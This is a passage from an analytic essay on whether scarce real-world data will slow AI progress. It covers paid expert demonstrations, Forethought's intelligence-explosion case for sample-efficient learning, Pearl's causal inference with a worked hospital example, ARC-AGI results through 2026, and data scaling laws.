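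### The trade in recorded work

AI companies are already buying some of the missing data. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI's Project Mercury has paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and notes that data-labelling firms such as Scale AI have moved from crowd workers to credentialed experts. Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes job listings at two such firms, Mercor and Surge. One is for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and another is for lawyers to write realistic due-diligence reports for mergers. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to produce examples, write marking schemes and explain their reasoning.

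Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has grown to billions of dollars a year over the past two years, compared with tens of billions on computing. Some of that computing, perhaps 20 percent by some guesses, also goes toward producing data.

Most of this money seems to pay for work that experts do specially for training. Forethought and Transformer both treat recording people at their ordinary jobs mainly as a proposal. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in the same job wore cameras and recorded their screens, they would capture about 300 years of experience in four months. Transformer reports that such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use directly. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job,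 a company would need months of footage to begin, and the first attempt to train on that footage would fail.

Skilled people are scarce as well. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for several leading AI companies. His current project needs experts at attacking AI systems, and he says there are only so many good ones to hire. He warns that companies that try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

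Firms have reasons not to share records of their work. A model trained on one firm's records could end up serving its competitors, and Forethought observes that AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on their data. It expects some firms to change their minds for a high price, or under exclusive deals in which the trained model works only for the firm that supplied the records. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that Noeri, a start-up with a similar approach, has raised $110 million to build models that draw on individual organisations' private data and keep learning after deployment.

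This trade weakens Reed's claim that only deployment can produce the data. A banker can demonstrate a spreadsheet model without any AI in the bank, and companies have found enough bankers willing to do it. Reed partly allows for this. He mentions that an AI company could build its own factories and record the workers, but replies that progress would still have to wait for slow and expensive activity in the real economy. That seems right, though it is milder than his original claim. Demonstrations made for training also lack consequences. The banker's spreadsheet may look excellent, but nobody invests based on it, so the record never shows whether the forecast was good.

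### Which domains should improve first

On this view, AI should improve in one domain after another as practice data arrives, rather than everywhere at once as models get larger. Hugh-Jones expects this to be a "slow grind". Code comes first, because the work itself is text and AI companies use coding AI themselves. Reed adds that some marketing, communications and legal work shares part of this advantage. Common office tasks should come next. Patel thinks companies can cover these fairly easily with paid examples and reinforcement learning, because so many people do them in much the same way.

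Work that depends on one employer's habits, like the biologist's slides, should take AI longer to learn. Work whose results arrive late or rarely should also take longer. Reed's examples are managing a Fortune 500 company and choosing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He expects AI companies to take over some industries themselves to get the data. He thinks the current holders of that data, including Ukraine, have more bargaining power than most of them realise.

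Rapid progress in code is only weak evidence for this order. Code has abundant records, is easy to check automatically, and is the work that AI researchers understand best and most want to automate, so several theories predict that it would improve first. A domain with only some of these advantages would be a better test. Reed would struggle to explain a new model that was much better at diagnosing boilers if nobody had sold its developer any repair records or used its predecessors on real callouts. If diagnosis stayed poor through several generations of models and then improved within months of a large repair company sharing its outcomes, supporters of the data-scaling view could still credit the rich data, but they would have to accept that the data came from practice.

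## The view that better learning methods will make scarce data enough

If a model could learn to diagnose boilers from a few hundred callouts, as an apprentice does, the firm wouldn't need five hundred other firms to pool their records with it. On the efficient-learning view, AI will eventually learn that well, and the shortage of real-world data will matter far less. Forethought makes a detailed case for this view, in three stages:

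1. AI companies keep scaling up their models until AI is as good as people at AI research.
2. AI then does this research inside a data centre, and each improvement helps it find the next. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion, because the gains come from better software while the stock of chips stays roughly constant.
3. The explosion produces a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a person, meaning that it needs no more examples than a person does to reach a given level of skill. AI companies then use it to teach AI ordinary jobs from modest amounts of data.

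Forethought agrees with Reed that today's methods need far more examples than most jobs can supply, but it doesn't expect AI companies to still be using those methods when they start automating these jobs.

### Learning methods and trained networks

Forethought thinks a sceptic who objects that a system developed in a data centre won't cope with a real kitchen would be confusing a trained network with the method that trained it. The method can start again on new data, as AlphaZero did with chess and Go. Similarly, a Transformer (the network design behind almost all language models) that was trained on text can't label photographs, but researchers can train a new one on images, sound or robot movements. In the same way, a physicist can't do a doctor's job, but the same brain could have learned medicine.

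Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. AI companies could aim for this kind of transfer deliberately. They might develop a method on coding and mathematics, test it on World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government IT systems, and adjust it until it worked on all of them. Forethought expects that such a method would also work on real-world jobs.

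These examples show that one method can work in many domains, but not that it can do so with little data. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes stresses in a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on why people seem to need so much less data than machines.

Methods often save data by building in assumptions about a domain. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous former Google Brain researcher, gives the example of convolutional networks, which scan an image through a small sliding window and so don't have to learn separately that a cat on the left of a photograph is still a cat on the right. That assumption helps with photographs but would be little use for tax law. So a method might need little data or work across many domains, but not both. People are the best evidence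 that a learner can do both, although they too start with assumptions that suit the world they live in.

### Four routes to an efficient learner

Forethought lists four routes to human-level sample efficiency and expects some combination to work. One is to find better algorithms for training a network from scratch. The human brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but Forethought is unsure about this route because it's unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far.

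Another is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its input without changing its weights. The boiler firm might give a model its fault guide and 30 past jobs, then ask about a new one. In-context learning already takes far fewer examples than training. Forethought thinks learning a whole job this way would probably require "neuralese", a memory made of the model's internal states instead of words.

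However, a model must learn slowly from a lot of text before it can learn new tasks quickly in context. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the parts of a network used for in-context learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. This approach would suit boiler repair if general text covers the physics and the firm's records cover the rest, but it would help less in a domain where even the background knowledge is missing.

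AI could also produce some of its own training data. Forethought argues that the important measure is how much real data a learner needs, however much it practises in simulation. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* discusses EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that learns how a game responds to its actions and uses that knowledge to plan ahead. After about two hours of real play on each of a set of Atari games, its mean score was 2.43 and its median 1.29, where 1 is human level. It still does badly at some games in which rewards are rare and the player has to explore for a long time.

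The same essay describes a way to get more from a fixed collection of text by training a model to write new documents based on related ones. This achieved up to about 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. Both techniques use extra computing power to reduce the data needed, and according to the essay, most future gains in sample efficiency will probably do the same. This reliance on computing power is a problem in Forethought's second stage, when computing power grows slowly. It matters less in the third, when companies could spend heavily on the jobs with the least data.

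The last route is an entirely new approach to AI. Automated researchers might find one by trying many ideas in parallel, but there is nothing to test yet.

### Recording a thousand people at work

Even an efficient learner would need some data from each job. Forethought proposes recording 1,000 people for four months, which would give a little over 300 years of experience. If a person takes three years to learn the job, that is about a hundred times what one trainee gets. Judging only by the amount of data, an AI could be a hundred times less sample-efficient than a person and still have enough.

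But the recordings would all cover the same four months. If the firm recorded its engineers from May to August, it would miss the winter breakdowns and the outcome of any two-year project. Covering 1,000 different jobs would require a million participants, and some skills are specific to one person's role. Forethought suggests that the AI learn those by shadowing the person doing the job, which would take longer.

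The four-month figure also depends on the assumption that everyone cooperates. Forethought admits that bargaining over data might fail even when a deal would benefit everyone. It imagines a sandwich industry in which Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the firm that held out takes $4 because it is now the scarce resource. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, down from $2. A deal among all three isn't stable either, because at least one firm gets $3 or less and could get $4 by holding out.

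Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is. Employees may resist their own replacement, it says, and the law may delay some uses of customer data, though it doubts the legal barriers are strong because companies already share sensitive data with cloud providers. It expects competition to overcome most resistance, since firms will struggle to hold out once a rival has adopted AI. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion. That guess depends much more on firms' willingness to share data than on the calculations about cameras, and it doesn't cover industries with little competition.

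### The slowdowns that Forethought expects

Forethought concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the first stage. AI has plenty of code to learn from but much less data that demonstrates research taste, the judgement needed to choose which experiments to run. One reader of the essay suggested that an intelligence explosion may be impossible until AI is roughly as sample-efficient as people, because researchers have to keep developing their taste as the field changes. If so, AI would need an efficient learning method before it could invent one. Forethought answers that AI could match human researchers overall while remaining weak at tasks that depend on research taste. People would keep doing those tasks, or AI would manage them through constant checking and very long reasoning.

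During an intelligence explosion, the human writing that AI learned from would start to go out of date. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs. If AI invents a replacement, there will be no human writing about it, and a few AI-written papers won't be enough while AI still learns poorly from small amounts of data. AI could then be worse than humans at using the techniques it had just invented. It could write a large and varied set of examples to learn from, but this would take extra resources, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax".

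Better data would also become harder to get. Companies now pay experts for examples, but once AI surpasses the best of these experts, it would have nobody left to copy. It would have to produce better examples by thinking for longer, or set itself problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

Forethought would be surprised if these slowdowns more than doubled the length of the explosion. In its example, without the slowdowns, AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it and one more month to reach superintelligence. With them, these steps take six months and a month and a half, so progress still accelerates.

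This works because the obstacles lengthen both steps by the same 50 percent. If they made the second step seven times as long, it would take seven months, and progress would be slowing. Forethought expects the percentage delay to stay constant because neither step can draw on human data. But it could grow if AI's work became harder to check as it moved further beyond what anyone had done.

Forethought also accepts that a shortage of computing power could block the explosion, because some new algorithms show their full benefit only in larger training runs. It doesn't count this as a data bottleneck, but the effect on the boiler firm would be the same, since the efficient learning method might never arrive.

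### Children, adults and language models

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words. Large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests. Patel's 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets 100,000 times as many, and one trained on 200 trillion gets a million times as many.

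*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that such comparisons are mostly unfair, because much of what looks like fast learning in people is earlier knowledge. A new network starts with nothing, while a child connects words to things she has already seen, heard and touched. The essay cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers disguised the objects in a simple platform game. People took less than two minutes to finish the original game but more than 20 to finish the disguised one, and many fell back on memorising moves. Most of the disguises had little effect on an AI agent playing a smaller version, because it had started without prior knowledge such as what ladders are for.

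Patel doubts that this accounts for the gap. People who are blind or deaf from birth take in far less through their senses but are just as intelligent. Evolution can't have supplied the equivalent of a trained network, because the human genome holds about three gigabytes and the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. He also points out that an educated adult doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language, whereas a pretrained model still needs a huge number of expert examples for each skill. This comparison is the most relevant to jobs, because both learners already have a general education.

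Larger models need less data, but Patel calculates that size alone can't make up the difference. Researchers commonly write a model's loss as a fixed floor plus two terms, one that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the data grows. In the formula that DeepMind published in 2022, the size term is about 0.8 times the data term when a developer divides computing power optimally between model size and data. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could be 1.8 times as large without changing the loss. Because the data term is inversely proportional to the 0.28th power of the amount of data, the model would need about one-eighth as much data (1.8^(1/0.28) ≈ 8). Patel rounds this to a factor of ten, but the gap is a factor of thousands or more.

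Byrnes suggests a fairer test, in which a general learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then gets 30 hours behind the wheel. He says no existing algorithm would then be able to drive like a person, or someone would have built self-driving cars that way. In reply, the essay gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That would be a great improvement on current systems, but it would still require several hundred times as much practice as a teenager gets.

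### Learning language from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, tests whether better methods can make up for scarce data. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category. One of the main tests uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent.

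*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) found that the best model scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90 percent, and studies suggest that children process grammar like adults by age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. On a test of rarer constructions, a model trained on 10 million words scored only 65 percent. When forming questions, models did barely better than guessing, whichever training text researchers used. Most of the models had an advantage over children, because they went through their text three to ten times.

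Progress hasn't been steady in recent rounds. In 2025, no entry in the 100-million-word category beat the previous year's winner, which Charpentier and colleagues had retrained under the new limits. Results did improve in the 10-million-word category. Some of the small models also matched a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on the main grammar test after training on a tiny fraction as much text, which suggests that basic grammar, at least, doesn't require trillions of words.

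The contest is a limited test of Forethought's forecast, because most entrants have little computing power and the forecast relies on automated researchers that could try far more ideas. But the contest does show that the problem is still hard when people work on it directly.

### Better algorithms or better data

Forethought's forecast of an intelligence explosion extrapolates from "algorithmic progress", the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that this requirement falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He also suspects that most of the fall comes from better data rather than better algorithms.

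Ho says the best argument for this comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge observes that Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, has practically the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all the difference to larger datasets that better match the tasks people test models on. He proposes settling the question by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

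*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Patel's website in September 2026, reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers combined public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the computing power needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15. If the two gains were independent, the factor would be about 44, so they overlap and can be only roughly divided between data and recipes.

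The models were also tiny by current standards. The researchers note that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that many innovations in model design made larger training runs possible. Ho describes a related effect: the same invention saves more computation as training runs grow. In one study he cites, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from using a few old inventions at larger scale. He isn't sure that this scale effect and better data fully explain the trend, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' output still found very fast progress.

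These estimates measure computing power, so they reflect sample efficiency only indirectly. A developer can save computing power by removing junk from the training data without changing the learning method. Forethought concedes that its forecasts are too aggressive if past gains came largely from better data and such gains are about to become harder. Ryan Greenblatt is more hopeful, suggesting that automated researchers could improve data selection quickly by trying many selections and keeping whichever trained the best model. But most of the datasets in the experiment were selections from the same crawl of the web, and better selection can't supply information that was never recorded, such as the results of an undocumented boiler inspection.

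### Real problems and missing information

Reed objects that researchers need real problems to test a learning method on. Forethought replies that AI companies will have at least one, because AI research is itself a real job that they can observe in full. They will also have reports from customers and paid experts, and evolution produced human learning without such reports.

This reply is good for office work but weaker for nursing or boiler repair, because digital tests mostly vary the subject. A video game and an accounting program involve very different subjects, but both respond within seconds and allow unlimited retries. A method could do well on hundreds of such tasks and still fail when a result takes three weeks to arrive and depends partly on what other people do, such as whether the householder bled the radiators.

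*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* describes a more basic limit. If someone says she has three siblings, the first male and the second female, even a superintelligence can't work out the sex of the third. Knowledge from elsewhere, such as family photographs, could help, but that is more data. The essay applies the same reasoning to built-in knowledge, which also has to come from somewhere. The boiler firm therefore can't use a better learning method to find out which of its repairs failed if nobody linked the repeat visits to the original repairs.

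Apprentices do learn the trade, so the information must be available to them, but some of it is information that a camera misses. An apprentice can feel whether a pipe is warm, ask why the engineer ignored the pump, and try a repair and find out that she was wrong. A reader of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* similarly argues that people can seek out exactly the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes. Even three hundred years of watching could therefore leave out things an apprentice would learn in three years of doing the work. An efficient AI might need only a few hundred callouts, but it would probably have to take part in some of them.

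## The view that learning patterns is not enough by itself

An apprentice who shuts a valve to see whether a pipe cools learns something she couldn't get from memorising other people's repairs. On the missing-structure view, learning from recorded patterns leaves a gap of this kind, which neither more records nor a faster learner of the same sort would fill. Its supporters make three separate claims about the gap:

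- A learner needs certain concepts, such as objects and causes, before it can make good use of data.
- Intelligence is the ability to cope with novelty, and stored patterns are no help with a problem that matches none of them.
- Observation alone can't establish what an action would cause.

People often treat these three claims as one, but someone could accept any one of them and reject the others. The claim about concepts is about how to design a learner, the claim about novelty is about how to measure one, and the claim about causes would apply to any learner.

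### Concepts to learn with

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts pattern recognition with model-building. Pattern recognition means looking for features that predict the right answer, while model-building means working out how something operates, so that the model can be used to explain, imagine and plan.

One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's game-playing network, DQN, practised for the equivalent of 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional who had practised for about two. Later versions reached 96 percent of the professional's score. The more lasting criticism was that DQN had learned which moves tend to raise the score, and would have needed retraining for each new goal. A person who has learned Frostbite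 can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by as little as possible.

Lake and colleagues traced this flexibility to ideas that children have very early, such as that objects persist when out of sight and that other people have goals. They took no position on whether these ideas are innate or learned. They also agreed with a reviewer that the human player's earlier experience was a large part of the advantage. A pretrained language model has earlier experience too, so their argument applies much more strongly to DQN than to today's systems.

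The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants more of the structure built in. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he discussed a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it is liable to answer 1110, because none of its training examples ended in 1. A person would grasp the rule "copy whatever is there". Marcus concluded that a learner needs symbols and variables, like those in an ordinary computer program, so that it can apply a rule to inputs it was not trained on. He has campaigned for "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine symbols and variables with neural networks.

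Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, also recommended hard-coding some basic knowledge of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He pointed out that every learner must assume something about its data before it can generalise from it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, agree that learners need such assumptions, but they expect systems to gain much of their general knowledge through self-supervised learning, such as pretraining. It is therefore possible to accept that a learner needs some structure without accepting that programmers must supply it.

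### What observation cannot settle

The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes the causal claim by distinguishing three kinds of question in *The Book of Why* (Pearl and Mackenzie, 2018). The first is how patients who take a drug tend to fare. The second is how patients would fare if doctors gave it to them. The third is whether a particular patient who took it and died would have lived without it. In general, no amount of data on the first question can answer the other two.

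Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same infection. Half received a drug, which doctors mostly gave to the sickest.

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

The drug appears to raise the death rate from 16 to 25 percent, yet in both severe and mild cases the patients who took it died less often. A model trained only on who took the drug and who died will predict that those who took it are more likely to die. This prediction is correct, and the hospital could use it to plan its intensive care beds. But if the hospital used the prediction to decide whom to treat, it would withhold a drug that saves lives.

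In a randomised trial, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so each group has about 500 severe and 500 mild cases. With the drug, 150 of the severe cases and 25 of the mild ones die, or 17.5 percent of the group. Without it, 200 and 50 die, or 25 percent. The drug works as it did before, but doctors no longer choose who gets it. In Pearl's notation, P(death | drug) is 0.25, the rate among people whose doctors chose to give them the drug, while P(death | do(drug)) is 0.175, the rate if everyone got it.

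The hospital could calculate the 17.5 percent without a trial if its records include severity and nothing else affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. Half of all its patients are severe cases, so the calculation would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5%. But the hospital would also have to know that severity came before the treatment, because the same figures can support opposite advice depending on the order of events, which the figures don't show. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) illustrates this with blood pressure. Suppose the rows of the hospital's table were "low blood pressure an hour later" and "normal blood pressure an hour later", with the same numbers, and the doctors had chosen patients at random. The drug would then be killing people by lowering their blood pressure, and the right comparison would be 25 percent against 16 percent.

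If nobody recorded severity, the file could reflect either a helpful drug given to sicker patients or a harmful drug given to average ones. With 1,000 patients in each group, the 25 percent figure has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points. A million patients in each group would reduce the margin to less than a tenth of a point, but the file would still fit both explanations.

### How a learning system can get causal data

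Pearl's argument applies to a learner that only observes, and current AI systems do more than that. A language model trained on medical journals learns from the results of thousands of randomised trials. It also learns from many informal experiments, such as a forum post by someone who turned down the pump speed and found that the banging stopped. Predicting such text well requires some knowledge of the effects of actions.

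Systems trained by reinforcement learning also act for themselves. When a coding agent changes one line and reruns the program, it is doing an experiment. Hospital software could do the same by choosing a treatment at random whenever the doctors were undecided. But the choice would have to be independent of the patient's condition. If doctors overrode the software for the sickest patients, the original error would return.

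A model can even learn how to experiment by watching an expert do it. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate an expert who ran experiments and then used the results. In new situations, the agents ran their own experiments, and found and used causal links that had never appeared in their training.

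This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a system trained on data can never learn about causes. It helps less where nobody has done the experiment. No boiler firm has ever chosen at random which part to replace, so there are no such results to learn from, and an AI would have to get them on real callouts. The causal claim then supports much the same conclusion as Reed's argument for practice in the world, but for a different reason.

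In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind study an agent whose payoff depends on several variables that influence one another. Someone alters one or more of the variables and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent picks a new way of acting. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent always makes the best choice across a large enough set of changes, the causal relationships that affect its payoff can be reconstructed from its choices. If its choices are only nearly the best, the reconstruction is approximate, and it becomes more accurate as the agent's losses shrink.

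Suppose, for example, that error code E5 usually appears on a boiler when its pump has failed. A model that merely links the two will send a pump to every house where the boiler displays E5. Then a faulty software update makes every boiler display E5, and the firm gives the model this information. To keep performing well, the model has to stop relying on the code, which amounts to representing that broken pumps cause the code and not the reverse.

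An observer can recover the probabilities in a similar way. Suppose an engineer has room for one part, a pump or a valve. Pumps cause 70 percent of faults in cold weather and 40 percent in mild weather, and valves cause the rest. If a fraction q of the callouts come in cold weather, the pump is the better choice when 0.7q + 0.4(1 − q) > 0.5, or q > 1/3. An observer who sees a perfect agent switch from valves to pumps at exactly q = 1/3 learns something about the fault rates, and further switches under other changes reveal the rest.

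Supporters of the missing-structure view can cite this theorem as proof that robust agents need causal models. Their opponents can reply that a system trained to cope with enough changes will have acquired one, whether or not anyone built it in. Both are right, because the theorem doesn't depend on where the model came from. It does mean that no method can produce a fully adaptable agent from data that leaves the causal relationships undetermined. The proof covers tasks such as diagnosis, in which the agent's choice doesn't alter the conditions that determine its payoff. An agent that faces only a few kinds of change may never need the full causal model.

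### Chollet's tests of novelty

Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system gains new abilities, so skill that developers produce with unlimited training data doesn't count. He would instead compare systems that start with similar knowledge and get similar amounts of practice on tasks they couldn't have prepared for. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats this efficiency as one sign of intelligence, but questions whether intelligence reduces to it.

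Chollet told The Decoder in 2024 that language models apply memorised patterns, which works well "until you introduce any amount of novelty". He favoured systems that solve new problems by assembling small programs from a growing library of reusable parts.

His ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system handles novelty. Each puzzle in the 2019 original shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player must discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists the latest official scores:

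| Version | Early AI scores | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% in 2020, 5% in 2024 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 0% for language models without reasoning | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.26% | 100% |

AI first scored well on ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the official spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 partly on the public training puzzles. Even so, Chollet saw in o3 an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had never shown, and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

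When ARC-AGI-2 came out, ARC Prize (2025) said it exposed gaps that don't close on their own through "scaling up". The best entry in that year's competition, which favoured small and cheap systems, scored 24 percent. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent in July 2026.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize (2026) reported that people could solve every game and that leading models scored 0.26 percent. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent in July, and OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, almost completed the test in September, about five months after the launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, each with a different harness, the software that controls what a model can see and remember. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model writes down, Astra scored 62.7 percent and cost $26,098 to run. With a harness that also preserves the model's hidden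 reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9 percent and cost $18,817.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. That is fair, but the rise on the standard harness, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months, is still very large. The second harness gives the model no information about the games. It keeps Astra from forgetting most of its thoughts after every move, a handicap that no human player had.

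Astra also learned the games quickly. With the second harness, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. But it was far more expensive than the human testers, whom ARC Prize paid roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that costs can also differ by a factor of more than a thousand between AI systems with similar accuracy on ARC puzzles.

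### What the scores mean

Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and that he brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The foundation calls Astra a step change but doesn't call it AGI, because the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals. Forrester, a consultancy, accuses sceptics in general of changing their criteria as AI improves, but ARC Prize had stated at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

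*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different criticism, that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The official scores give this some support, because what one model had learned about grid puzzles was little use in an unfamiliar game. Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 percent on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 percent on those of ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55 percent on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

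Even Astra's result is hard to interpret by Chollet's definition. Counting actions measures a player's experience within a game, but not how many similar games it practised on beforehand, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. In February, Chollet had predicted that models would master ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year", and faster if the big companies targeted it, according to a post quoted in a Hacker News discussion with intenex. If they did target it, part of the score comes from practice on similar games. Still, the games that count towards the score were new to Astra, and it worked out their rules from fewer moves than people needed, which a system that could only replay stored solutions couldn't have done.

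### Failed forecasts and surviving claims

Several predictions from this side have failed. ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after it could finish the games, and acknowledges it was wrong. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described neural networks' persistent difficulty with ARC puzzles as exactly what its theory predicted. That difficulty disappeared within months, which must count against the theory if the difficulty was evidence for it.

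In November 2025, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* claimed that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and said that a millionfold increase in data and computing power was unlikely to change this. It also put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000. A year later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which removed one of the main supports for that forecast, though the forecast itself is still open.

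In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) claimed more narrowly that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization", which is harder to judge. Much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and reasoning, which fits his claim. But as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, these methods built on pretrained models and did not use the hand-built concepts he had once recommended.

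In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) regards Astra as a vindication of his case for symbolic models of the world, which he had made for nearly a decade, often against hostility. While playing, Astra wrote itself compact notes in its own code-like shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. These notes suggest that symbolic models are useful, but not that engineers must design them in, since Astra seems to have invented the notation as it went along. OpenAI has revealed too little about the system for us to be sure of this, as Marcus himself complains.

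He also doubts that the ability is robust and expects trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. In a later essay on the Riemann proof, he stresses how much the proof depended on Alpöge's guidance, the proof-checking program Lean, and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have no comparable tool or library. This part of his case has held up better than the forecasts about puzzles, although it concerns checking tools and recorded knowledge more than how neural networks learn.

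None of these results affects the causal claim. A player of ARC-AGI-3 can press a button, see what happens and try again, but a file of old hospital records doesn't allow that kind of experiment. If the severity column were missing from the file, even a model with a perfect ARC score couldn't calculate the 17.5 percent. It might have learned enough to flag the possibility that the doctors had treated the sickest patients, and to suggest getting the missing column or running a trial, but someone would still have to run the trial.

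## How much improvement more data buys

If hospital files don't record severity, a million more of them won't make up for the missing information. When the files do contain what a model needs to learn, more of them should make it more accurate, and researchers have measured by how much. Most of these measurements come from language models, because a laboratory can train hundreds of small ones on different amounts of text and compare their losses.

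### The scaling formula

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants, which researchers choose to fit the formula to their results as closely as possible.

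E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. If a forum post begins "My boiler is a", several brands could come next, and even a perfect model could only give each one its correct probability. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third, which we can call the data error, comes from having too little text (Lovelace, Belardi et al., *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, 2026).

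The exponent b determines how much more data a developer needs to reduce the data error. To halve that error, the developer has to double D^b, which means multiplying the data by 2^(1/b). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated b at 0.28, so halving the data error would take 2^3.57, or about 12, times as much data. Halving it again would multiply the data by another 12, to about 140 times the original amount.

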